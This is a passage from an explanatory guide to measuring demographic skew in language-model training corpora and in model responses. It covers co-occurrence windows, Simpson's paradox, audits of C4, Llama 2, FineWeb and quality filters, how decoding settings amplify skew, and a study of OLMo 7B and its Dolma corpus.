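These measures all start from co-occurrence, the appearance of two terms in the same document, sentence or window of words. Church and Hanks explain that narrow windows pick out fixed phrases and wide ones broader links in meaning. In 44 million words of news text, whenever "bread" and "butter" occurred within five words of each other, they were exactly two words apart. The distance between "man" and "woman" varied much more. Church and Hanks chose a window of five words as a compromise. Valentini and colleagues used ten, Yahia and colleagues used 40 on either side, and *How far can bias go?* used whole sentences.

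A wide window includes pronouns that are far from the word "surgeon", but it also includes more pronouns that refer to people who have nothing to do with surgery. Repeating the count with two or three widths shows how much the result depends on the width. An association that appears only in wide windows may reflect shared topics rather than how writers describe people.

The order of words can also carry information, which is lost in a count that ignores order. Church and Hanks found "man" before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times, and they mention sexism as one possible source of such asymmetries.

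No choice of window excludes every sentence like "she called the surgeon", which mentions a woman who is not the surgeon. Suppose an auditor reads a sample of the surgeon documents and finds that the man is the surgeon in 75% of the documents about men, while the woman is the surgeon in only 25% of those about women. The 800 documents about men would then contain about 600 male surgeons, and the 200 about women would contain about 50 female surgeons. Women's share of surgeons would be 7.7% rather than 20%, so co-occurrence would have hidden most of the skew. Co-occurrence could also exaggerate a skew, for example if most of the men were patients.

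A parser, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, can reduce these errors. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a version of PMI that counts only adjectives and verbs linked to a gendered person. In "she called the surgeon", this would link "she" to calling and not to surgery. To connect "she" with the surgeon in "The surgeon was late. She apologised", the auditor needs coreference resolution, in which a program identifies whom a pronoun refers to. But if that program is more likely to match surgeons with "he" than with "she", it will add the stereotype to the measurement. The auditor should check the program's accuracy separately for men and women.

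*How far can bias go?* uses a simpler method, which discards any text that contains both male and female words. This removes sentences such as "she called the surgeon, but he was busy", in which a plain count would link "surgeon" to both genders. The method still counts "she called the surgeon" as a link between women and surgery, and it discards texts in which men and women interact.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns that leaving the default group unmarked can also distort associations. If writers specify "female surgeon" but rarely "male surgeon", counting the words "female" and "male" will make surgery look more female than it is. Pronoun counts are less vulnerable to this because writers use pronouns whether or not the person's gender is unexpected.

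### Separating the sources

An association in a whole corpus may not exist in any of its parts. Suppose the invented corpus combines a medical archive with a parenting forum:

| Source | Documents about men | Of which mention a surgeon | Documents about women | Of which mention a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical archive | 5,200 | 780 (15%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Parenting forum | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 3,600 | 120 (3.3%) |
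| Whole corpus | 6,000 | 800 (13.3%) | 4,000 | 200 (5%) |

In both the archive and the forum, surgeons appear in a larger share of the documents about women than of those about men, yet in the whole corpus they appear in a much larger share of the documents about men. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because the archive is mostly about men and often mentions surgeons, while the forum is mostly about women and rarely mentions surgeons. The odds ratio for the whole corpus is 2.9 in favour of men, but the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the odds ratios of the separate sources, gives 1.4 in favour of women.

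The association can also vanish within each source yet remain in the whole corpus. If surgeons appeared in 15% of the archive's documents about women and 2.5% of the forum's, neither source would link surgery to gender, but across the corpus surgeons would still appear in 13.3% of documents about men and 3.8% of those about women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) relays a warning that conclusions from word co-occurrence are likely to over-generalise when a dataset mixes different kinds of text.

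An audit of what a model learns from should present the table for the whole corpus as its main result, because the model trains on all of it. It should also include the table by source, which explains the association and suggests a remedy. In this example, adding medical text about women would address the cause, but asking the archive's writers to write differently about women would not, because they do not avoid female surgeons. If the question is instead whether a particular source treats men and women differently, that source's row is the main result.

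The table by source may also help explain a model's responses. A model can learn to recognise the style of a source, so a prompt that resembles a medical article might lead it to reproduce the archive's pattern rather than the whole corpus's.

Splitting the data by source can also hide the skew an auditor set out to measure. This corpus links surgery to men partly because women are absent from the archive. An auditor who reported only the comparison within sources would conclude that the corpus favours female surgeons, although it has four times as many documents about male surgeons.

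Splitting the data is more useful when it removes the influence of another variable. Monroe and colleagues compared female and male senators within the Democratic Party, because Democrats had more women senators than Republicans and were also more likely to raise women's issues. The clearest remaining difference was whether senators spoke of a "woman" or a "mother". Auditors should choose their splits before seeing the results, since trying many splits is another form of multiple testing.

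### Combinations of attributes

Separate tables for gender and race can both look balanced even when a combination of the two is missing. If 500 of 1,000 surgeon documents are about Black men and 500 are about white women, each gender and each race has half the documents, but none is about a Black woman. Only a table that counts each combination of gender and race would show this.

Each attribute added to such a table leaves fewer documents in each cell. Two genders, five ethnic groups, six religions and four age bands make 240 combinations, and with 100 occupations there are 24,000 cells. If 10 million documents describe people and one in 1,000 mentions a surgeon, there are 10,000 documents about surgeons to divide among the combinations. If 40% of those are about women, 10% of the women are over 65, and 1% of the older women belong to a particular minority, only four documents remain. In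 practice there would be fewer, because writers rarely state all these attributes.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable with counts this low. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, is valid but will detect only the most extreme skews. Auditors usually do better to choose a few combinations in advance, search the whole corpus for them, and merge categories where that makes sense. However, a merged category such as "other religions" can hide a group that is missing altogether.

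*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts a method from software testing to this problem. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the possible combinations of inputs they have tried at least once. Once is often enough, because many faults occur every time a particular combination appears. An AI model learns from repetition, so one example of a combination may have no effect on it. Lanus and colleagues therefore measure how often each combination occurs in the training data.

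An auditor could apply this to a corpus by setting a minimum number of documents for each combination. Two genders, three age bands and two ethnic groups make 12 combinations. If all 12 appear at least once but only seven appear in 100 or more documents, simple coverage is 100%, and coverage with a minimum of 100 documents is 58%.

Lanus and colleagues found that skew in these frequencies could make performance better or worse, and that adding more data did not always help. Their findings support publishing the count for each combination, not just whether it is present. They used classical machine-learning methods on a single public dataset, so their study does not establish how many documents a language model needs.

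### Tone as an attribute

An auditor can analyse tone the same way as occupation, with a column for each kind of regard. The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Group B | 100 | 800 | 100 |

Each group has as many positive sentences as negative ones, so the average tone score would be zero for both. But group A appears in twice as many negative sentences as group B, and χ² is 95, far above the threshold of 5.99 for a table of this size. Cramér's V, which extends phi to larger tables, is 0.22. Publishing the positive, neutral and negative shares for each group shows this difference, which an average would hide.

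Tone also depends on the source. If group A appears mostly in news and group B mostly in encyclopedia articles, a difference in tone may come from the kind of text, so the auditor should also compare the groups within each source. The auditor can find which words are responsible by calculating log-odds with a prior separately for negative and positive sentences. The 2021 survey of gender bias describes a model that analyses the words used about men and women jointly with their sentiment.

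Differences in tone can also come from the classifier. To check for this, the auditor can take sentences about group A, replace the group's name with group B's, and classify them again. If the classifier labels otherwise identical sentences more negatively when they name group A, some of the gap in the table comes from the classifier's bias.

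## What have audits of real training corpora found?

Most published audits of real corpora only count descriptors. Few run a significance test, but with millions of documents, chance could rarely explain the gaps anyway. A bigger weakness is that few auditors state their reference distribution. In nearly every corpus, "he" appears in more documents than "she", and Christianity is the most frequently named religion. The order of smaller groups often changes with the word list.

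### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first audits of a web-scale corpus. It examined C4, which Google made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The audit covered the 365 million documents in C4 and those that a blocklist filter had removed. The filter deleted every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, such as "porn" and "sex". It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

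Much of the deleted text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the 16 clusters that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", had a higher PMI with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. In a sample of deleted documents that the auditors read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

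To find out whose writing the blocklist removed, researchers used a model that estimates a document's dialect, trained on 60 million tweets using their locations and census figures on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Comparing removal rates requires no outside reference, and the gaps are far too large to be chance.

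The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity of these dialects. African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the removal rates imply a share of about 0.11% before the blocklist, so it was already very rare in the text that the other filters had kept. The dialect model may also miss some of it, because it was trained on tweets and people write differently on web pages. These figures describe dialect rather than the race of authors, since a Black author who writes a company's website in standard English would count as White-aligned.

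### Reading Meta's percentages

Each descriptor's percentage in Meta's 2023 audit of its Llama 2 corpus is a share of the documents that contain some term in the same category, as the earlier example of "female" showed. Because these percentages are easy to misread, the last column of the table converts seven of them to shares of all English documents.

| Descriptor | Category | Documents with any term in the category | Share of those documents | Share of all documents |
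|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Nationality | 14.8% | 69.4% | 10.3% |
| European | Race and ethnicity | 19.5% | 20.7% | 4.0% |
| Female | Gender and sex | 5.9% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| Christian | Religion | 7.9% | 33.2% | 2.6% |
| Chinese | Nationality | 14.8% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| African | Race and ethnicity | 19.5% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| Gay | Sexual orientation | 6.7% | 14.8% | 1.0% |

"Christian" has a higher published percentage than "European" but appears in fewer documents, because the percentages are not shares of the whole corpus. The published figure for "gay" is one in seven, but only about one document in a hundred mentions the word.

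Ambiguous words distort these percentages further. Meta dropped "straight", "white" and "black" from its lists of the most common terms, but apparently not from the category totals. The five terms it lists for sexual orientation add up to 30%, so at least 70% of the documents in that category contain none of them. Many probably contain "straight", as in "straight line". If so, "gay" appears in far more than the published 14.8% of documents that actually mention sexual orientation.

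Meta described "he" as over-represented because more documents contained it than "she", which implies that the two words should appear in equal shares of documents. It also reported a Western skew in the terms for nationality, race and religion. It did not compare these results with any population or other outside reference, and it ran no statistical test.

### Men and women

*ROBBIE* gives its figures as shares of all documents, which makes them easier to use. It covers 642 million documents from Common Crawl, 17 million from OpenWebText2 (web pages that Reddit users linked to), 6 million from English Wikipedia and 0.8 million from HackerNews, a technology site. It also quotes pronoun counts that Google published in 2022 for the training data of its PaLM model.

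Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted words instead of documents. They compared the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads, with a replica of the 3-billion-token corpus used to train BERT, an early language model. They wanted to know whether small, cheap models could stand in for larger ones in bias research, so they used each corpus as the reference for the other.

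| Data | What the auditors counted | Male | Female | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Documents with the pronoun, out of those with any gender pronoun | 50.7% | 28.5% | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Texts with the pronoun | 30% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Common Crawl | Documents with the pronoun | 47.9% | 26.6% | 1.8 |
| OpenWebText2 | Documents with the pronoun | 52.5% | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | Documents with the pronoun | 39.5% | 14.4% | 2.7 |
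| HackerNews | Documents with the pronoun | 27.3% | 7.2% | 3.8 |
| BabyLM | Gendered keywords, out of all words | 2.07% | 1.03% | 2.0 |
| BERT replica | Gendered keywords, out of all words | 1.83% | 1.30% | 1.4 |

Male terms are more common than female terms in every row, but the percentages can't be used to rank the rows because not all share the same denominator. Llama 2's 28.5% for "she" is equivalent to 21% of all documents, which is lower than Common Crawl's 26.6%. The ratio in the last column avoids this problem because the denominator cancels out.

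However, the ratio also depends on the length of the documents. If an auditor joined Common Crawl's documents at random into batches of ten, about 95% of the batches would contain "she" and more than 99% would contain "he". The ratio would fall from 1.8 to nearly 1, even though the text would be the same. A corpus of long documents therefore looks more balanced than a corpus of short ones, and part of HackerNews's high ratio could come from short posts. Document length doesn't affect the word counts for BabyLM and the BERT replica, but those counts can't be compared with the document counts above them.

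The choice of descriptors can even reverse the direction of the measured gender skew. In Common Crawl, "female" appears in 3.5% of documents and "male" in 2.7%. *ROBBIE* found the same order in OpenWebText2 and Wikipedia, but not in HackerNews. It offers the explanation Meta gave for Llama 2, that writers tend to leave "male" unstated. An auditor who counted only these two adjectives would report that three of the four public corpora mention women more often than men.

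Trhlik and colleagues conclude that their two corpora have similar proportions. Women's share of the gendered keywords is 33.2% in BabyLM and 41.5% in the BERT replica. Both shares are below half, but the gap of about eight percentage points is hardly negligible. The researchers did not test this difference or set a margin in advance for how similar the corpora had to be.

The balance of male and female words also varies by kind of text. In the Spanish datasets that Derner and colleagues measured, male words outnumbered female ones by about four to one in proceedings of the European Parliament and by five or six to one in news. News also had the highest ratio of male to female words among the four English datasets. These datasets are for testing translation systems and are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, but they suggest that adding news to a corpus would raise its ratio of male to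 female words.

Little comparable work exists on post-training data. Gadhia and colleagues found a slight lead for female words in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, the opposite of the pattern in pretraining text, so the two kinds of data may not share a skew.

### Race and religion

"Christian" is the most common name of a religion in Llama 2's data and in all four of *ROBBIE*'s corpora. Christian terms are also the most common religious terms in BabyLM and the BERT replica. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports the same for FineWeb, a large open corpus of filtered Common Crawl text, based on counts of six religious terms in a sample of about 10 billion tokens.

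The order of the other religions is less consistent. "Jewish" appears in more documents than "Muslim" in Common Crawl (1.35% against 1.15%) and Wikipedia (1.36% against 0.83%), but in fewer in OpenWebText2. In the BERT replica, Muslim terms are four times as frequent as Jewish ones. Since about three quarters of BERT's corpus was Wikipedia, where *ROBBIE* found the opposite order, the reversal probably comes more from the keyword lists or the unit of counting than from the text. One list may include words such as "mosque" or "Islam" where the other has only the adjective.

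Whether either group is over-represented depends on the population used for comparison. The world has more than a hundred Muslims for every Jew, but in the United States Jews outnumber Muslims. Common Crawl's figures for the two groups are nearly equal, which would greatly over-represent Jews relative to Muslims compared with the world population, but slightly over-represent Muslims relative to Jews compared with the US population. *ROBBIE* mentions only that Christianity is also the largest religion in the United States.

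Asian terms appear less often than white or Black terms in both of the corpora that Trhlik and colleagues compared. In Llama 2's data, too, "Asian" appears in fewer documents than "African". But "Chinese" alone, which Meta counts as a nationality, appears in more documents than either. Writers often mention a person's nationality instead of their race, so an audit that separates the two categories can make Asian people look much rarer in the corpus than they are. This problem is smaller for African Americans, whom writers seldom identify by an African nationality.

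A count also doesn't show what kind of page mentions a group. *The FineWeb Datasets* scores how characteristic each word is of the documents that contain a group's name. The words "dating" and "singles" scored far higher for "Jewish", "Christian", "Muslim", "Hindu" and "Buddhist" than for "atheist", so some of the mentions of religion in FineWeb must come from dating sites. An auditor who used the counts to measure how much a model can learn about Judaism would be including dating advertisements.

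### Tone

Audits of sentiment differ on which group is mentioned in the most negative text. Elazar and colleagues averaged the sentiment of whole sentences that contained terms for gender, race or religion. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but terms containing "black", such as "black man", scored lower than the others in every corpus. Udagawa and colleagues found that "white" had the highest share of negative sentences among racial and ethnic terms in Common Crawl.

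Both results could be right, because sentiment describes the whole sentence, while regard describes the attitude toward the person in it. A sentence about police shooting an unarmed Black man has negative sentiment but may express no negative regard for the man. A sentence about a white supremacist has negative regard for a white person. The sentiment gap could also come from the software. Elazar and colleagues used TextBlob, which scores words from a fixed list. If that list scores "black" itself as negative, the gap would appear in every corpus, whatever the sentences were about. The name-swapping check described earlier would show how much of the gap comes from the tool.

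*The Pile* (2021) introduced the corpus of that name and compared the average sentiment of words in the same sentences as "he" and "she". It found no significant difference overall, but warns that this does not make the corpus free of gender bias, since the words that appeared with each pronoun differed.

Udagawa and colleagues combine word frequency with regard. For each word, they calculate how much more often it occurs with one group than with the average group in the same class, and how strongly its appearance with that group is associated with positive, neutral or negative regard. They keep the lower of the two scores, so a word ranks high only if both are high. For "Arab", frequency alone produced an uninformative list, with words such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". The combined score put "terrorist" and "bomb" near the top of the negative list and "generosity" and "hospitality" on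 the positive one. The method ranks words without testing significance, so it is better suited to suggesting stereotypes to check than to establishing them.

The tone towards a group can also vary by source. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the same paragraphs as "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% were positive near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was no gap in those from Al Jazeera. A developer could therefore change the gap by changing the mix of sources, although this would also affect other groups.

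### Countries and regions

Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages in C4 and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03% as many (about 27 pages), although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. This is one of the few audits with an outside reference, but a Nigerian business can rent a server in Virginia, so the figures may reflect where sites are hosted more than where their writers live.

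In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, using clues in each web address, such as a country code. When they checked addresses with high-confidence labels, the label matched the server's country only 22% of the time. They treat neither the label nor the server's country as ground truth, and they advise against reading their labels as the location or nationality of a document's author.

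Their method assigned a region to 26% of 30.9 billion documents. The largest group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because British sites often have addresses ending in ".uk" while American ones mostly use ".com", which isn't tied to a country. Chichewa from Malawi had only 546 documents. Many of the smaller collections also come from very few websites. Of the nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region they studied in detail, a third got more than half of their documents from a single site.

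They also tested whether text in one language differs between countries by measuring the distance between regions' mixes of cultural topics. To estimate how much distance chance alone would produce, they randomly split each region's documents in half 50 times and measured the distance between the halves, which was below 0.002 in 95% of cases. The distance was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and 0.071 between Indian and American English, so a single figure for a language can hide large regional differences. It is less certain which topics account for these differences, because the automatic topic labels agreed with human judges in only 22% of cases.

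An earlier version of the same analysis, which included only about a fiftieth of the English text, seemed to show that the corpus had almost nothing on several Caribbean cultural topics. The gaps disappeared when Al Ghussin and colleagues used all the English documents, so sampling had caused them.

### What filters change

The C4 blocklist is a crude filter, and developers have since relied more on classifiers that score a page's quality. Lucy and colleagues reproduced ten filters that select for quality or for English and applied them to the websites in their collection. They compared the results with the unfiltered collection, so they could measure each filter's effect without deciding what the web ought to contain. Unlike most of the audits above, theirs also used statistical tests.

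One of the filters imitates the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. When this filter dropped the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. When it kept only the top 10%, it retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Another filter, trained on Wikipedia alone, removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Across all five quality filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

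Subject matter explains much of this. A classifier trained to select pages that resemble news will score journalists' pages higher, and an estate agent's page is mostly listings. But subject matter does not fully explain the geographic differences. One tool for detecting English removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Asian pages still scored lowest on all the English detectors after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and in others the tools misclassified the names of local people, places or products as foreign text.

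Some results did not favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, and a country's scores had no significant link to its economic output. However, Lucy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a filter of the type used for GPT-3 favoured school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

Filtering can also change what a corpus associates with each group. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. In FineWeb, "woman" was associated with words such as "dating", "love", "family" and "police", and in FineWeb-Edu with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children". For "man", "war" and "king" replaced "police", while "god" remained. The filter seems to have replaced the associations of dating sites and crime reports with those of health advice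 and history books, which are also skewed by gender.

The same comparison roughly measures which dialects the filter favours. Perplexity measures how badly a model trained on a corpus predicts a text, so a higher figure means a worse fit. The table shows perplexity for two sets of tweets and for a forum from the "manosphere", a group of sites often hostile to women.

| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Increase |
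|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | 133% |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 99 | 192 | 95% |
| Red Pill forum | 34 | 43 | 27% |

The educational filter worsened the fit for all three, as expected for informal writing, but it did so most for African American English. A developer who wanted less misogyny in the corpus would welcome the change in the last row, but the loss in the first row is much larger.

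Anyone can repeat such comparisons for FineWeb or C4 because the documents are public. Google and Meta published pronoun counts for PaLM and Llama 2, but the later audits (2024 to 2026) cover public crawls and open datasets, not the data behind commercial models. Lucy and colleagues found that the documentation of prominent commercial models was often too vague to show even which filters the developers had used.

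## How does an imbalance in the data become a skew in the responses?

A base model picks up a skew from its corpus because pretraining rewards it for giving each token a probability close to how often that token comes next there. A separate procedure then turns these probabilities into text, and it can preserve the skew or enlarge it.

### From frequencies to probabilities

Suppose that in the invented corpus, "he" comes after "The surgeon said that" four times as often as "she", and ignore every other continuation. Each time, the training algorithm calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives "he" a probability of p, the average loss is

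loss = −0.8 × log p − 0.2 × log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.50 when p is 0.8 and rises to 0.64 when p is 0.95, because a confident model incurs a large loss each time "she" comes next. The minimum is at exactly 0.8, so pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating the corpus's skew as well as for ignoring it.

Training approaches the minimum loss through many small adjustments. If p is the probability the model assigns to "he", each "he" in the corpus raises the log-odds of "he" in proportion to 1 − p, and each "she" lowers them in proportion to p. When 80% of these pronouns are "he", the average adjustment is proportional to 0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × p, which simplifies to 0.8 − p. Training therefore raises p when it is below 0.8, lowers it when it is above 0.8, and on average leaves it unchanged when it matches the corpus.

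Real models only approximate this result. Few prompts appear word for word in the corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar passages. If the corpus rarely mentions an occupation, the model may rely on related occupations or on the overall shares of men and women. A representation skew could then affect responses about an occupation that has no association skew.

The frequencies also depend on context. Men appear in 80% of the surgeon documents in the invented corpus, but "he" may not follow "The surgeon said that" 80% of the time, because the person mentioned in a document is not always the surgeon. If a prompt mentions "the surgeon and her patients", a good model will give "she" nearly all the probability, however skewed the corpus is. The skew in the data affects responses most when the prompt doesn't indicate the person's group.

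### From probabilities to responses

Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Plain sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that has learned an 80 to 20 split writes "he" in 80% of its responses. Developers often shift probability toward the more likely tokens before sampling, because very unlikely tokens can make a text incoherent. One way is to lower a setting called the temperature, T, which is 1 in plain sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^(1/0.7), or about 7.2 to 1, which makes the split 88 to 12. Another way is top-p sampling, which keeps only the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

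The table shows how often each method would write "he".

| Learned probability of "he" | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p at 90% | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These methods favour whichever group is already ahead, rather than men as such, so they would also make responses portray nurses as female more often. Under greedy decoding, even a lead of 51 to 49 becomes 100 to 0.

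One word choice can also determine the gender used throughout a response. Once the model has written "he", the later pronouns usually agree, so a thousand greedy responses to the same prompt would all contain the same male surgeon. Van der Linden and colleagues found something close to this when two of their models gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. Either sharpened sampling or already lopsided probabilities would produce that pattern, and an auditor who sees only the responses can't tell which did. Auditors of responses should therefore report the decoding settings.

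### Measuring amplification

Let d be women's share of the data about an occupation and r their share of the responses about it. The simplest measure of what has changed is

change in women's share = average over occupations of (r − d)

If women are 20% of surgeons in the data and 5% in the responses, the change is −15 percentage points. If the model also raises women's share of nurses from 80% to 95%, the average change over the two occupations is zero, even though the responses exaggerate both skews.

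A formula for amplification therefore has to compare distances from a reference share, q:

amplification = average over occupations of (|r − q| − |d − q|)

With equal shares as the reference, the distance rises from 0.3 to 0.45 for both surgeons and nurses, an amplification of 0.15. This measure can also mislead, because distances have no direction. If 80% of the surgeons in the responses were women, the distance would still be 0.3 and the amplification zero, even though the skew had reversed. Publishing both measures avoids either mistake.

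### Testing the responses

To test a model, an auditor writes open prompts, which don't state the attribute being tested, and counts how often each group appears in the responses. The binomial test works as it does for documents. If 80% of the surgeons in the training data are male, the expected number of male surgeons in 1,000 stories about a surgeon is 800, with a standard deviation of about 13, so chance can't explain a count of 950.

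Since an auditor can generate almost any number of responses, the effect size matters more than the p-value. For two shares, a common choice is Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The arcsines are in radians. A gap of 15 percentage points gives an h of 0.48 between 95% and 80%, but 0.30 between 50% and 35%. The formula gives more weight to gaps near 0% or 100%, where a few points can be the difference between a small minority and none at all. Cohen suggested treating an h of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

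In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) applied both the test and the effect size to four models. They asked the models for profiles of people that included politics, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status and occupation. The prompts either stated a person's gender, race or age, as in "Hispanic male", or hinted at it with a name such as Jose. The researchers then compared the profiles with real-world shares for each group.

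Given men's names, GPT-4o mini described 499 of 500 people as liberal. The effect size, h = 1.98, is very large and implies that the real share is about 26%. The model also described nearly everyone else as liberal, whatever their gender or race, so its profiles differed greatly from the population but little between groups. Another model, Command R+, linked politics to race and gender. When the prompt stated the person's race, it described 60% of white people as conservative, 16% of Hispanic people, 2% of Asian people and no Black people. It also described 70% of men and 18% of women as conservative. Wang and colleagues call a gap from real shares deviation bias and a consistent link between a group and a trait stereotype bias. An audit that measured only one of these biases would misjudge one of the two models.

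Many of the tests used only 50 profiles per group, which is few for a rare trait. When the prompt stated that the person was Black, GPT-4o mini produced no conservatives, but the difference from the reference share was not statistically significant. The effect size (Cohen's h = −0.35) implies that about 3% of the reference group were conservative, and at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no conservatives 22% of the time.

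Names are also an imperfect signal of race. When given names meant to suggest a white person, GPT-4o mini described 80% of the people as Jewish and 4% as Christian, and its answers differed significantly when the prompt stated the race explicitly. The religious split may reflect the particular names more than how the model portrays white people.

Comparing responses with real-world demographic shares can show that the responses are skewed, but not whether they follow the training data. Testing that requires comparing the responses with the training data itself.

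### One model and its corpus

*How far can bias go?*, published in its final form in 2026, makes this comparison for OLMo 7B, an early model in the OLMo series. The Allen Institute trained it on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. The researchers searched Dolma for 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each. They split the documents into sentences and looked for those containing both the occupation and a gendered word from lists of 15 female and 15 male terms.

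Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's shares in the corpus were also generally lower than in US labour statistics.

To collect responses, the researchers wrote 23 prompts: 13 neutral ones, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", five that praised the worker and five that criticised them. They ran each prompt 50 times for every occupation with four decoding settings: plain sampling, a temperature of 0.7, top-p at 90%, and top-k sampling, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens. They did this for the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with fine-tuning and preference training. This produced just over 3 million responses. As with the corpus, they discarded texts that contained both male and female words.

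The table shows the stereotypical association score, the average distance from equal shares. The brackets show how many percentage points women's share rose or fell compared with the corpus.

| Sector | Corpus | Base model | After fine-tuning and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 (−7.3) | 0.23 (+10.0) |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 (−5.7) | 0.18 (+46.6) |
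| Life and social science | 0.24 | 0.28 (−5.4) | 0.31 (+51.8) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 (−12.6) | 0.31 (+37.0) |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 (−5.6) | 0.27 (+18.2) |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 (+2.7) | 0.33 (+29.3) |
| Average of all sectors | 0.25 | 0.35 (−8.5) | 0.25 (+27.1) |

The base model amplified the skew. Its average score was 0.10 higher than the corpus's, and women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors. After fine-tuning alone, the average score was 0.21, and women's share was 10.5 points higher than in the corpus.

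After preference training, women's share had risen by 27 points, although the average score was 0.25, the same as the corpus's. The matching score therefore doesn't show that the model reproduced its data. Life and social science, for example, went from about a quarter women to about three quarters, which reversed the direction of its imbalance but hardly changed its distance from equal shares. Nearly all occupations moved towards women, but they kept part of their old order, and construction stayed mostly male.

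### Why did the base model amplify?

Since pretraining rewards matching the corpus, the base model's extra skew needs an explanation. Decoding is an obvious candidate, because three of the four settings sharpen the probabilities. *How far can bias go?* found that decoding settings and prompt types both had statistically significant effects on women's share. Together, though, they accounted for only about 2% of the variation for the base model (R² = 0.022).

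A low R² does not rule out a noticeable effect, because most of the variation is between occupations. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, and one of the four settings lowered it by 5 points in every occupation, that setting would account for only about 1% of the variation. Comparing the average women's share under each setting would be a clearer test.

Sharpening also can't explain the whole pattern. It should raise women's share in occupations that lean female, but their share fell in personal care, which leans female in the corpus. The prompts may have contributed, because many describe a typical worker, as in "The [occupation] works", and older text often uses "he" for a worker of unspecified gender. The model could have matched the corpus on such sentences and still have written about women less often than Dolma does on average.

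The rule for discarding mixed texts could also add to the measured skew. Suppose each person in a response has an 80% chance of being male, as in the data, and each response mentions two people whose genders are independent. Then 64% of responses have two men, 4% have two women and 32% have one of each. Once the auditor discards the mixed responses, men make up 64 / 68, or 94%, of the people who remain. The model would appear to have amplified the skew even though it matched the data person by person. The rule would distort counts of the corpus less, because a sentence usually mentions fewer people than a whole response. An auditor could check for this distortion by counting only the worker's gender in each response.

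The base model and the later versions received different prompts, which weakens the comparison between them. A base model can only continue a text, so it received unfinished sentences, while the tuned versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." Asking for a specific person may produce more women than continuing a general statement does. Part of the 27-point rise could come from this difference, but the rise seems too large for the wording alone to explain.

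### What a correlation measures

The same study also calculated Pearson's correlation across occupations between women's share of the data and their share of the responses. A correlation of 1 means the two shares rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The study describes the correlation as strong for the base model and moderate to low for the tuned versions.

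Responses can correlate strongly with the data without matching it. The table gives women's share of three occupations in an invented corpus and in the responses of two invented models.

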